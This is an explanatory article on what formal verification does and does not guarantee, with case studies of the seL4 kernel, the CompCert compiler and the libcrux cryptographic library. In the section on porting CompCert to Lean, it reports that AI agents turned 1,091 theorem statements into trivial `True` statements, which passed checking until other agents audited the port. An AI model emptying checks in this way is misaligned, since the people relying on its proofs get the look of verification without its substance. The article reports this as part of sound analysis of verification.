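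No machine-checked proof shows that the seL4 team's list of conditions is complete. If the team had missed one, Isabelle would still have accepted everything they did prove. In most of the verification, a missing condition would make a later step fail, but here a person has to notice it. The team writes on the project's assumptions page, "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

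### Which versions have a proof

The seL4 source code can produce many kernels, depending on the processor and on the options developers choose. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that someone who has downloaded seL4 does not necessarily have a verified kernel. The verification status below includes Proofcraft's announcements of June and August 2026.

| Configuration | What the team has proved |
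|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite board | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality, machine code, system initialisation |
| 32-bit Arm, three other listed boards | Functional correctness |
| 64-bit Arm | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality, machine code |
| 64-bit RISC-V with real-time extensions | Functional correctness |
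| 64-bit Intel | Functional correctness, without the fast path |

The *fast path* is an optimised route through the kernel for the most common messages. *System initialisation* is done by a program that sets up capabilities from a written description, with a proof that the result matches the description. The setup matters because even a perfect kernel cannot isolate two programs if their capabilities let each write to the other's memory.

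None of these proofs covers the standard multicore version of seL4. Proofcraft is extending the proofs to a design that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core.

### The defect record

The seL4 project reports on its proofs page that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in verified code since 2009, or an integrity defect since the team finished the integrity proof. The project runs hundreds of tests on every code change, and products have used the kernel for over a decade. The project also reports small defects in every class of unverified code within verified configurations, including boot code and assumptions about hardware and compilers. The two faults of July 2026 fit this pattern, except that a crash of the whole system is not a small defect.

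Configurations without a proof have had worse faults. Version 16.0.0 also fixed one on Intel processors that let a malicious virtual machine and its monitor run their own code with the kernel's full powers. The 14.0.0 notes of seL4 (2025) describe a flaw, present since version 4.0.0, that allowed the kernel to be crashed through the same virtualization feature. These comparisons are rough because the configurations differ in size and number of users. Still, every defect the project reports was in a place that the proofs did not cover.

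A functional correctness defect here, though, is only a difference between the code and the specification, so a mistake that appears in both does not count. A fault described in the 14.0.0 notes may be an example. On Arm, the kernel could undo changes that a virtual machine's monitor had made to timer registers. Alison Felizzi found this fault, and Ryan Barry found it independently during the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm, which came after the proof of functional correctness. It is unclear from the notes whether the verified configuration had this fault, but if it did, the specification must have allowed it.

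More such reports may follow, because AI systems have made it easier to search the unverified parts. According to the project's news page, version 17.0.0, released later in 2026, resulted from an audit of code that the proofs do not cover, in both verified and unverified configurations. The seL4 project thanked Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, for reporting several of the issues.

### What a proof like this is worth

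In 2018, Toby Murray, first author of the paper that presented the 2013 theorem, and Paul van Oorschot distinguished a proof from the claim that a system is secure. A proof is a deduction about a model, so no observation of the world can refute it, whereas the security claim is about the world and a single attack can refute it. The proof supports the claim only to the extent that the model matches the machine and the model's attacker matches real attackers.

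Murray and van Oorschot compare lists of assumptions to the fine print in an insurance policy. In February 2018 they found over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's own FAQ explained why the proofs don't guarantee this. Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand the main seL4 theorem well enough to give two lectures on it, he told them.

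Murray and van Oorschot also argue that a proof has side effects, because people change the code or restrict its use to make the proof work. Ideally, these changes and restrictions would be the same ones that stop real attacks, but they know of no way to measure how far the two sets overlap. For example, the confidentiality proof bans interrupts, but a system whose components all come from trusted developers may need its memory isolated and not need protection from leaks through interrupts. If that system uses interrupts, the theorem does not apply to it, even though the part about memory would probably still hold. As of 2018, nobody had proved the memory part alone for systems that use interrupts. Some changes could even do harm, since the scheduler that the team added for the proof might itself create timing channels.

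The seL4 project argues that its assumptions "are not limitations or problems", because a complete list reduces what people have to check from many thousands of lines of code to a few small, specific pieces. Klein made the same point in 2009, writing that the proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation". Murray and van Oorschot accept this as one benefit of a proof. They add that working through a proof can also expose problems by forcing people to examine a system closely, as it did with capability deletion.

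The known defects support the project's position that its list of assumptions shows where to look for faults. A reader of the list would have known to examine cache operations and thread switching, where the July 2026 faults were. Even so, no one used it to find the cache fault for many years. Some entries also take much more work to check than their length suggests. "The hardware behaves as the model predicts" is one line, but the Arm model that Murray and van Oorschot examined has around 7,000 lines of definitions. A reader would have to check all of them and also notice anything the model leaves out.

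Murray and van Oorschot also ask whether a proof loses all its value when one of its many assumptions is false. Logically, the theorem guarantees nothing about a machine on which an assumption fails. They expect the proof to keep much of its value in practice, but they know of no way to measure how much. The cache fault suggests they are right, since the project reports no errors in the verified C code on 32-bit Arm systems, although the fault made the assumptions false for those systems for years.

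## What went wrong in and around the CompCert compiler?

For some processors, the seL4 team checks the compiled kernel against its C source. The developers of CompCert, an optimizing C compiler for critical software, instead proved the compiler itself correct, so nobody has to check its output program by program. Led by Xavier Leroy, they wrote most of the compiler in the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq.

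### The theorem and its two conditions

For CompCert, a program's *observable behaviour* is its sequence of input and output operations, including accesses to variables declared `volatile`, together with whether and how it ends. CompCert's manual notes that this leaves out running time and memory use. Let $\mathrm{Beh}_{C}(p)$ be the behaviours of a source program $p$ under CompCert's formal description of C, and $\mathrm{Beh}_{Asm}(a)$ those of an assembly program $a$ under its description of the processor. CompCert's *Module Complements* contains the theorem in this form:

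$$\mathrm{compile}(p) = \mathrm{OK}(a)\ \wedge\ p \text{ cannot go wrong}\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{Beh}_{Asm}(a) \subseteq \mathrm{Beh}_{C}(p).$$

The theorem has a subset sign because C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments. A proof that every behaviour of the C program is acceptable and that none goes wrong also applies to the assembly program.

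The condition $\mathrm{compile}(p) = \mathrm{OK}(a)$ means that the compiler finished without reporting an error. A compiler that rejected every program would therefore satisfy the theorem. So would an extremely slow one, because the theorem does not guarantee success within a reasonable time, as *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* (2023) points out.

A program *goes wrong* when it does something that C leaves undefined, such as writing past the end of an array. Here is an example:

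```c
int allowed(int i) {
    int ok = 0;
    char seen[8];
    puts("checking");
    seen[i] = 1;
    return ok;
}
```

The function returns 0 when `i` is between 0 and 7. If `i` is 8, the write falls just outside the array, and on a real machine that byte may belong to `ok`. The theorem then allows the compiled program to do anything, including return a nonzero value, even though nothing in the code assigns a new value to `ok`. In its full form, the theorem still guarantees the behavior before the fault, so the program prints "checking". To rule out the fault, it has to be shown separately that `i` stays in range, for example with a proof about the source code.

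The proof covers only the middle of the compiler. A C file first goes through a preprocessor, a parser and a step called *elaboration*, which works out types and rewrites some constructs into simpler ones. Then 15 verified passes turn the resulting syntax tree into a list of assembly instructions. Other code prints this list as text, and an outside assembler and linker, such as GCC's, produce the final program. According to the manual, the developers have proved about 90% of the compiler's algorithms correct, including all the optimizations. Apart from the parser, the steps before and after the 15 passes have no such proof.

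### Six processor-years of random programs

Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each print a checksum of their final global variables. The team compiled each program with several compilers and compared the checksums. A compiler whose checksum differed from the majority was probably wrong. This comparison works only if each program has a single correct result, so Csmith has to avoid all 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C99 standard.

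Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. In CompCert, the first silent error they found involved this function:

```c
int bar(unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` is a signed integer, either 0 or 1, and $-1$ is less than both, so the function should return 1. CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC produced code that returned 0, as an unsigned comparison would, because $-1$ becomes 4,294,967,295 as an unsigned 32-bit number. This bug and five like it were in the unverified front end, so the proof started from a syntax tree that already had the wrong meaning. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the verified part to include C's rules for converting integers.

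After these repairs, Yang and colleagues spent about six processor-years testing the early 2011 development version of CompCert and could not make it produce wrong code. They had managed to do so with every other compiler they tested. They called it striking that CompCert had none of the "middle-end" bugs they had found in all the others. These are bugs in the passes that transform and optimize a program between reading it and writing it out.

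This is good evidence about those passes, because Csmith's designers built it to test them, but weaker evidence about other parts of the compiler. In 2011 Csmith's test programs did not include floating-point numbers, strings, unions, recursion or function pointers, and its designers considered it rather poor at checking whether a compiler follows the finer points of the C standard.

John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1, which he set to do a lot of *inlining* (replacing a function call with a copy of the function). He found no wrong code in either. GCC and Clang, which he ran for comparison with their optimizers off, did almost as well, and the only error was one by GCC in the first million. So an unverified compiler can pass this test if it does not try to optimize. Regehr's reason for using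 CompCert was that it produces faster code than GCC or Clang do with their optimizers off. He expected GCC and Clang to miscompile a few programs in every million with their optimizers on.

Leroy replied that Csmith had also found "a bunch of nasty missing cases" in which the new version's back end stopped with an internal error. These errors don't violate the theorem, because it applies only when compilation succeeds.

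### A constant that did not fit

Two more of the bugs that Yang and colleagues found came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. They made the compiler produce code like this:

```
stwu r1, -44432(r1)
```

The instruction makes room on the stack for a function's local data by moving the stack pointer, `r1`, down by 44,432 bytes. But the real instruction has only 16 bits for this constant, so the constant must be between $-32{,}768$ and $32{,}767$. The model had no such limit, so its version of the instruction moved the pointer by the full amount, and the proof was correct for a processor that could do this.

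The assembler rejected the instruction, so the user got an error message instead of a faulty program. An assembler that silently kept the lowest 16 bits would have been worse. The constant would have become

$$-44{,}432 + 65{,}536 = 21{,}104,$$

and the stack pointer would have moved up, into memory that belonged to the calling functions.

CompCert's developers knew about the missing limit. In a comment in the model for version 1.6, CompCert's *Library Asm*, they say that they do not try to capture the 16-bit restriction and that the assembler will report an error if a constant is too large. The comment is still in a more recent version, CompCert's *Module Asm*, along with an assurance that the code generator "is careful to respect this range". As with seL4, someone looking for faults could have started from the developers' account of what they had left out.

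Similar faults have kept appearing on other processors. AbsInt's *CompCert Release 17.10* (2017), notes from the company that sells CompCert, lists an addressing overflow on Arm caused by large stack frames. CompCert's *Release 3.10, 2021-11-19* (2021) mentions an overflowing offset on 64-bit x86. Release notes from 2024, reposted by NewReleases, report another on Arm, involving floating-point constants.

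### Where errors can still enter

In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examined everything that must be correct for CompCert's output to be correct. They covered the official releases and two forks, including CompCert-KVX, which adds optimizations and support for the KVX processor. The table gives the main past faults they list.

| Fault | Where it was | Effect |
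|---|---|---|
| `sizeof` used an outer variable instead of a newer one with the same name | Elaboration | An array of 3 bytes instead of 4 |
| Unnamed fields in structures had a slightly different meaning from other compilers | Front end | Different initial values |
| Memory copy mishandled overlapping registers, on four architectures | Expansion of instructions | Silent wrong code |
| Memory copy did not check alignment, on 64-bit Arm | Expansion of instructions | The assembler rejected the code |
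| Some multiply-and-add instructions had their operands in the wrong order | Printing | Wrong instruction, in rare cases |
| "nand" came out as "and", in CompCert-KVX | Printing | Wrong instruction, in rare cases |
| The model omitted registers that some instructions overwrite, on three architectures | Assembly model | None at the time |
| The model gave 0 as the result of some invalid memory reads, in CompCert-KVX | Assembly model | A proof could have relied on a false value |

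Most of the faults were in the last steps, where unverified code expands and prints instructions. According to Monniaux and Boulmé, they arose because writing a correct print statement for each of hundreds of instructions is tedious, some instructions have many special cases, and nobody had systematically tested them all. The "nand" fault went unnoticed until random programs exposed it, because the compiler uses that instruction only for the rare expression `~(a & b)`.

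CompCert's assembly language includes *pseudo-instructions*, which stand for short sequences of real instructions. These sequences may overwrite registers used as scratch space, so CompCert's model of the assembly language has to list every register that each pseudo-instruction overwrites. Some of these lists were incomplete for 64-bit Arm, 32-bit Arm and RISC-V. The compiler's output was apparently still correct, because CompCert kept no needed values in the missing registers.

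A function that calls no other functions does not need to save its return address in memory, and some compilers save time by leaving the address in its register. Some of CompCert's pseudo-instructions used that same register as scratch space, but the model did not include this. If someone had added the optimization for 64-bit Arm or RISC-V, a function could have lost its return address, "though all proofs would go through".

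CompCert's *Release 3.5, 2019-02-27* (2019) describes two other errors of this kind. The PowerPC model misinterpreted register 0 in some memory accesses, and the x86 model set a flag wrongly after comparing floating-point numbers. According to the notes, the generated code was right in both cases but "was proved correct against the wrong specification".

The description of C can also be wrong. CompCert assumes that `malloc`, the function a program uses to request memory, never fails. In theory, a verified optimization could use this assumption to delete the programmer's check for failure, though Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that does. Two projects can also interpret C differently. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser of the seL4 project, who argues that compiling seL4 with CompCert would not complete the chain of proof, because nobody can be certain that the two proofs make the same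 assumptions about the language.

CompCert also calls algorithms that have no proof, such as the *register allocator*, which decides which values to keep in registers. The allocator is written in OCaml, and a verified checker examines its output every time. This saves proof effort, since a bad output makes compilation fail and cannot produce wrong code. But Rocq treats the allocator as a mathematical function, which always gives the same output for the same input, and OCaml code need not do so. Monniaux and Boulmé illustrate the problem with a function $f$ that returns the value of a counter and increases it at each call. It can be proved in Rocq that $f() = f()$, yet the two calls return different values when the program runs. To miscompile a program this way, CompCert would have to call the allocator twice on the same input and then depend on the outputs matching. Monniaux and Boulmé think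 this is unlikely but not obviously impossible.

They found no bug that came from these outside calls, from the tool that translates CompCert's Rocq code into OCaml, or from Rocq itself, although they cite an estimate of one critical Rocq bug a year. They observe that academics put much effort into removing these risks, while the bugs that reached users came from printing and expanding instructions. They recommend first checking the assembly model against the real platform.

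Their account also covers where CompCert's code meets other code. The theorem covers whole programs compiled with CompCert and, since version 2.7, programs whose files CompCert compiles separately. It does not cover programs that mix CompCert's output with GCC's. The two compilers have to agree on details such as which registers hold a function's arguments. CompCert's manual lists the known differences, but people wrote that list by hand. The external assembler and linker can also introduce errors. For some processors, AbsInt sells a tool, Valex, that compares the final binary with CompCert's output.

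Monniaux and Boulmé conclude that none of the problems was in the verified parts of CompCert. The theorem nearly implies this. If the models and unverified code were right, miscompiling a program that met the theorem's conditions would require a fault in Rocq or the translation to OCaml. Monniaux and Boulmé also put the number of bugs in CompCert releases many orders of magnitude below that of ordinary compilers, but CompCert does less than GCC or LLVM. According to its manual, it has no loop optimizations yet, and the code it generates is about 10% slower than GCC's at the lowest optimization level. The Csmith result is better evidence for the value of the proof, because one tool tested all the compilers in the same way.

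### Changes and discoveries since then

CompCert's developers have moved some of the risky code into the verified part of the compiler. Since version 3.10, that part has handled *bit-fields*, which pack several small values into one machine word. Before that, an optional unverified step translated them.

New bugs have continued to appear in the unverified code and the models. Version 3.11 of CompCert, released in 2022, corrected the RISC-V model's treatment of "not a number" values. According to the 2024 release notes, the compiler used a wrong instruction to allocate stack space on Windows and printed the name of an Arm register incorrectly. Version 3.17, from February 2026, fixed mistakes in the elaboration of `switch` statements and in compile-time arithmetic.

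Monniaux and Boulmé called for systematic testing, which now exists for another verified compiler, Axon, written by an AI coding agent. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes tests of Axon's parser, assembly model and printers.

AI agents have also ported CompCert itself. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that agents directed by one expert translated the verified part of version 3.17, for 64-bit x86, from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The port has the same verification boundary as the original. The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, leaving most of the proofs for later. In the first audit, other agents compared the translation with the Rocq source and found that 1,091 theorem statements had become simply `True`. Lean had accepted these statements, and attempting the proofs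 would not have exposed the problem, because `True` is trivial to prove.

Wang and colleagues then compared the finished port with the original on 22,062 test cases, and the compiled programs behaved differently in 37. In 35, code from CompCert or the port passed a structure to code from GCC, which read it from the wrong place, as the difference in conventions would predict. Another case used the variable name `__stringlit_1`, which C reserves for the compiler. CompCert 3.17 accepted the program and silently produced wrong output, while the port rejected it. The last case involved undefined behaviour. The team also compared the two compilers' intermediate code after each of nine stages, and it was identical for all 18,807 programs compared with optimization on.

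The agents then improved the port. In 24 hours, GPT-6-astra added loop unrolling, instruction scheduling and other optimizations while keeping the correctness theorem intact. On 29 small tests, the compiled programs ran 11.7% faster than those compiled with the original CompCert. If agents can add verified optimizations this quickly, dormant errors in the formal models become more dangerous, because each new optimization may rely on a part of the model that no earlier one used.

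Testing the compiler is a poor way to find some of these errors. Wang and colleagues point out that if a rule in the port's description of C made too many programs undefined, none of their test results would change. For example, if the rule made every division undefined, the compiler would still translate division correctly and pass every test, but the theorem would no longer guarantee the result of any program that divides.

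## Why did bugs turn up in verified cryptographic libraries?

Libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal uses, had ordinary bugs in code that no proof covered. Parts of its formal specification were also wrong, and testing could not have exposed those mistakes because the corresponding code was right.

Cryptographers want proofs because testing can miss some of the worst bugs in their code. *Hard-to-Find Bugs in Public-Key Cryptographic Software*, by Steinbach, Großschädl and Rønne, describes an error in the OpenSSL library's code for squaring large numbers. The code mishandled a carry for about one input in $2^{64}$ on 32-bit machines and one in $2^{128}$ on 64-bit machines, so random tests had practically no chance of finding the error. It stayed in the library for ten years. According to Positive Technologies' *Apple has published the formal verification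 results for its implementations*, Apple's recent proofs exposed a missing step in an early version of its signature code that ordinary testing had not detected.

### From a published standard to a library

Verification usually starts with a published standard, such as FIPS 203, the US standard for ML-KEM, which is a method of agreeing on a secret key that is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. Researchers write the specification by transcribing the standard's formulas into a proof language. They then write a much faster implementation and prove that it computes the same results. Around this core, programmers add wrappers that applications can call and routines that use the special instructions of particular processors.

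HACL*, a library whose code is in Firefox and Linux, follows this method in F*, the proof-oriented language used in the quicksort tutorial. The KaRaMeL compiler turns the verified F* into C. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that 245,000 lines of F* produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines of C "stubs" do jobs such as converting numbers to the machine's byte order.

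Cryspen, whose chief research scientist Karthikeyan Bhargavan worked on HACL*, develops libcrux. For newer algorithms, Cryspen's programmers write Rust, and a tool called hax translates it into F* for the proof. The Rust code is what runs, so a translation error could make the proof apply to a different program. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) criticises hax on these grounds, counting 35 transformation steps and 113 operations described by axioms. For older algorithms, libcrux uses HACL* code translated into Rust, with handwritten, unverified wrappers.

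The proofs of both libraries mostly concern source code, so users also have to trust a compiler. (In November 2026, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, presented AI-written proofs about Signal's compiled code.)

### Thirteen vulnerabilities and a rival

In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reported thirteen vulnerabilities, eleven of them new, in libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries from Cryspen (which the paper calls CE Labs). Nine of the thirteen were in unverified code, and four were in specifications and proofs.

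Nadim Kobeissi runs Symbolic Software, a consultancy that audits cryptographic code. In May 2026 Symbolic Software (2026) released hpke-ng, a direct competitor to hpke-rs, and advertised it with benchmarks against that library. Cryspen sells verification. Readers therefore have reason to be wary of how both sides describe the matter, but much of the evidence is public code.

### Byte order in Signal's ratchet

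Signal keeps changing its encryption keys during a conversation, so that someone who steals one key can read only a few messages. The mechanism is called a *ratchet*. In October 2025, Signal announced a post-quantum ratchet that uses libcrux's ML-KEM.

In ML-KEM, the sender uses the recipient's public key for *encapsulation*, which produces a secret and a ciphertext. The recipient then recovers the same secret from the ciphertext. Libraries normally offer encapsulation as one operation, but Signal's design needed it in two steps. Bhargavan (2025) explains in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* that Cryspen wrote the two-step interface at Signal's request. In a copy of Signal's code, Docs.rs' *spqr-syft 0.85.3-beta.5*, the first step produces 960 bytes of ciphertext and a saved state of 2,080 bytes. The second step reads that state and produces the last 128 bytes of ciphertext.

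Kobeissi reports that libcrux's *backends*, which are versions of the same code for different processors, handled byte order inconsistently. Byte order is the order in which a program saves the bytes of a number. The number 3,000 is $11 \times 256 + 184$, so it can be saved as the bytes 11, 184 or 184, 11. A program that reads the bytes in the opposite order will get $184 \times 256 + 11 = 47{,}115$.

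If the second step misreads the saved state, the last part of the ciphertext is wrong. ML-KEM gives the recipient no error message for a bad ciphertext and instead computes a different, random-looking secret. The problem shows up later, when messages don't decrypt. *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, Red Sky Alliance's summary of Kobeissi's paper, reports that this happened to Signal users on several operating systems until a fix arrived.

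The Signal code includes a test that runs both steps and checks that the two sides get the same secret. But the test runs both steps in a single process, where they would normally use the same backend, so it is poorly suited to finding disagreements between backends.

In his 2025 announcement, Bhargavan described the ML-KEM implementation as "formally verified for panic-freedom, functional correctness, and secret independence". He introduced the new interface in the next paragraph without saying whether the proofs covered it, so a reader could easily have assumed that they did.

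A proof about numbers can be valid without covering how those numbers are converted to bytes, and byte order has caused bugs in this sort of code before. OpenSSH, the remote-login program, includes C code generated from libcrux, and a 2024 patch distributed by openSUSE fixes OpenSSH's ML-KEM key exchange on big-endian machines, which use the less common byte order. Bhargavan also gives byte order as his example of the bugs users found in the HACL* stubs.

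### Correct arithmetic and missing checks

hpke-rs implements HPKE, a standard for encrypting messages to someone's public key. It can use X25519, in which each party has a private number and a public point on an elliptic curve. Each multiplies the other's point by their own number, and both get the same secret point.

A few points are useless for this purpose, because adding eight copies of such a point $P$ gives the curve's zero element. X25519 private numbers are always multiples of 8. If the private number is $a = 8k$, then

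$$aP = k(8P) = k \cdot 0 = 0.$$

The secret is all zeros whatever the private number is, so anyone can work out keys that depend only on the secret. The HPKE standard therefore requires programs to stop if the secret is all zeros. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, reported in *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* that hpke-rs did not check for this.

No proof of the multiplication could have caught this, because zero is the correct answer and the code that called the multiplication had to reject it. Symbolic Software treats the fault as one of the most severe, but how much it helps an attacker depends on the protocol. Someone who can swap a public key for a bad one can often swap in their own key and read the messages anyway.

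Another hpke-rs bug could cause nonce reuse, the same problem that the KRACK attack exploited in WPA2 devices. HPKE uses a counter to make a fresh nonce for each message, and hpke-rs stored that counter as a 32-bit number. The library checked for overflow against a limit of $2^{96}-1$, which a 32-bit number cannot reach. After about 4.3 billion messages in one session, the counter silently returned to zero and the nonces repeated. That takes 50 days at a thousand messages a second, so it might happen on a busy server but not on a phone.

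In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who was on neither side, found the first of the thirteen bugs to become public. He noticed that libcrux produced different signature keys from the same seed on two kinds of Arm machine. Some Arm processors have an instruction that speeds up SHA-3, a function that both ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on. On processors without it, libcrux used unverified substitute code, which passed the wrong arguments. According to GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025), this led to wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures. Bhargavan, who introduced the bug, writes that the machines he tested on never ran the substitute code.

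The other three faults in this group vary widely in importance. In one protocol, a single malformed ciphertext crashed the program because a wrapper ignored the error that the verified decryption code correctly returned. The correct line was in the code but had been commented out. A wrapper for Ed25519 signatures set five bits of the random seed to fixed values too early, leaving 251 random bits. Symbolic Software accepts that this is still far too many to guess.

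The last case concerns ECDSA signatures. If $(r, s)$ is a valid signature, so is $(r, n-s)$, where $n$ is a fixed number for the curve. Bitcoin accepts only the smaller of $s$ and $n-s$, because a second valid signature can change a transaction's identifier. libcrux accepted both. It is debatable whether this is a bug, since many programs don't need signatures to be unique, but for those that do, the specification lacked an intended property.

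### Signatures that other libraries would reject

ML-DSA is a signature scheme standardised as FIPS 204. Each signature contains a list of numbers, $\mathbf{z}$. Large values could reveal information about the secret key, so the signer must start again if any number in $\mathbf{z}$ has an absolute value of $\gamma_1 - \beta$ or more. The verifier must reject signatures that break this limit.

In the smallest version, ML-DSA-44, $\gamma_1$ is 131,072 and $\beta$ is 78, so the limit is 130,994. The libcrux verifier mistakenly used $2\gamma_1 - \beta$, which is 262,066. The signature encoding can't represent a number larger than 131,072, so the check could never fail. This is another case of vacuity, this time in the code itself. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) traces the mistake to a single expression that begins with 2 where the signing code has 1.

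The second departure from the standard involved *hints*, a list of positions where the verifier has to adjust its calculation. A running total of hints for each row of numbers follows the list. ML-DSA-44 has four rows and allows 80 hints, so no total may exceed 80. libcrux compared the previous row's total with this limit instead of the current row's, so it never checked the last row. If an attacker set the last total to 84, the verifier would read the four totals as hint positions.

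An honest signer never produces such signatures, so tests that only sign and verify would pass. But a dishonest signer could create a signature that libcrux accepts and other libraries reject. This matters, for example, when many programs must agree on whether a certificate is valid. Symbolic Software also argues that the hint fault gives forgers extra freedom, but it presented no forgery.

Both faults were in modules outside the checked proofs. Cryspen's proofs for ML-DSA concentrated on components such as arithmetic and encoding, while the top-level code that decides whether to accept a signature had no proofs. Cryspen fixed both faults on 4 March 2026. GitLab's *libcrux-ml-dsa* advisories list another signature-verification bug, in which the code for Intel processors mishandled an edge case that should lead to rejection.

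### Proofs that nobody ran

F* lets developers *admit* a module, which means accepting its statements without checking the proofs, much as "sorry" does in Isabelle. Developers do this to save time while they work on something else. In libcrux, some modules stayed admitted, and three mistakes survived in the ML-KEM specification and proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* describes them.

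One was a wrong constant. ML-KEM shortens its ciphertexts by rounding numbers to $d$ bits, and the recipient scales them up again by multiplying by 3,329 and dividing by $2^d$. To round a division to the nearest whole number, one adds half the divisor first and then drops the fraction:

$$\mathrm{Decompress}_d(y) = \left\lfloor \frac{3329\,y + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor.$$

The specification's decompression function added 1,664 instead of $2^{d-1}$. The number 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down, and is the correct constant for compression, the function just before it. With $d = 4$, zero should decompress to zero, but the specification gave $1664/16 = 104$. Symbolic Software slightly overstates the error when it writes that the two formulas disagree on every input for every relevant $d$, since with $d = 11$ both turn 0 into 0 and 1 into 2.

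Another mistake was a missing step in encryption. ML-KEM multiplies polynomials quickly by first converting them with the *number-theoretic transform* (NTT), a relative of the Fourier transform. A program has to convert the product back before adding it to ordinary polynomials. The specification included this step for decryption and for one half of the ciphertext, but omitted it for the other half. An English comment in the Rust code gave the correct formula.

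Finally, a lemma about reading 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, stated that they all fit in one bit. A change titled "remove admit" had introduced the lemma, which someone had apparently copied from the one for 1-bit numbers.

The running code was correct in all three places, so checking the proofs should have exposed each mistake. F* cannot normally prove that a correct function equals a different one, or that 4,095 fits in one bit. Nobody could have completed these proofs without noticing the mistakes, although Symbolic Software writes that even complete proofs would have shown that the code matched the wrong definition.

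By default, the libcrux build accepted modules that were slow to check without verifying them, so the false lemma in one of these modules went unchecked. The proof procedure for that lemma also accepted everything in this mode. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no script that switched full checking on. Cryspen's own status table nevertheless listed the module as verified for correctness.

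*RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a flyingpenguin blog post sympathetic to Kobeissi, reports his claim that F* checks proofs for only 58.4% of the deployed ML-KEM code and for none of the backend that 64-bit Arm devices use. That backend matters to Signal because most phones have Arm processors. Cryspen had partly disclosed this gap. Its README for version 0.0.3, which Rust Digger reproduces, named only the portable and Intel code as verified.

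Kobeissi says that Amazon's verified cryptographic code has the same types of gap, but that Amazon manages them better. According to Red Sky Alliance's summary, Amazon states that it has verified portions of its library, checks the proofs automatically on every code change, and keeps machine-readable records of what it has proved for which platforms. Users can therefore see which parts have been verified, although gaps remain.

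The ML-KEM code in libcrux may be correct even though its proofs are incomplete. In March 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) ran its own test suite on libcrux, which passed 54 ML-KEM tests and failed none. A tester using the name bshastry compared libcrux with two other libraries in 77.7 million calls and found no differences in their results.

### A multiplication that ignored its second number

The fourth fault in the proof code is the only one that checking every proof would not have exposed. Many Intel processors have *AVX2* instructions, which operate on several numbers at once. F* cannot look inside a processor, so Cryspen's developers had to describe what each instruction does. For ML-DSA they defined a helper function for multiplying two 16-bit numbers, and wrote

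$$\mathrm{mul}(x, y) = x \cdot x.$$

The second $x$ should have been $y$. The same file contained several axioms about this function that contradict the definition, including the axiom that multiplying by zero gives zero. For $x = 3$ and $y = 0$, the definition gives 9 and the axiom gives 0, so F* could in principle prove anything about the code.

The contradiction went undetected because the developers had hidden the definition from Z3, the solver that does most of the proving, and given it only the axioms. If they had tried to prove the axioms from the definition, they would have failed at once and found the typing error.

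Every proof built on this file loses its formal guarantee because, as Symbolic Software notes, the solver "would accept incorrect code as correct". Symbolic Software concludes that the proofs are therefore worthless, which is probably too strong. The axioms describe ordinary multiplication, which is what the processor does, so a proof that used only those axioms, and never the hidden definition, may well have reached a true conclusion. The running code uses the real instructions, so the fault could not make it produce a wrong signature.

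### Cryspen's reply and the HACL* record

Bhargavan replied to the first findings on 12 February 2026, before Symbolic Software published the four faults in specifications and proofs. He argued that verification can eliminate whole classes of bugs from large parts of a codebase, so that reviewers and testers can concentrate on the rest. He did not claim that it makes a library free of bugs, and wrote that verified libraries need manual review and testing as much as any others and that users have to trust the compilers and the proof tools.

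His evidence is the record of HACL* from 2017 to 2026. The developers twice found bugs in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the C stubs, typically on platforms that the project's tests did not cover, even though the stubs make up little more than 1% of the C and assembly. This is a maintainer's summary, without a count of the stub bugs or a list that others could check, but it fits the pattern in seL4 and CompCert.

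The two specification bugs deserve more attention than he gives them. After finding them, the developers had to change the code as well as the proofs, so the code had been wrong even though its proof was valid. The libcrux specification faults were less serious in this respect because the libcrux code was correct.

Bhargavan wrote of libcrux that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Whether Symbolic Software refuted this depends on what "verified code" means. If it means Rust code whose proofs F* has checked, none of the four later faults is a counterexample, because all four were in specifications or proofs. If it means everything Cryspen marked as verified in its status table, the false lemma is a counterexample. Bhargavan also wrote that every change must "reverify all the code" before Cryspen accepts it. That is hard to reconcile with the build settings Symbolic Software found,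 under which the slow modules were never fully checked.

The two sides agree on more of the technical facts than their language suggests. Both think verification is valuable and that most of the bugs were in unverified code around a verified core. They also agree that such code needs ordinary testing and review, and that developers should state exactly what they have proved. Cryspen began revising its documentation the week of Bhargavan's reply. The two sides still disagree about whether Cryspen's earlier descriptions were merely simplified or misleading. For someone choosing a library, knowing the verification status of each module in the build is more useful than settling that dispute.

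## Where do testers find bugs in other verified systems?

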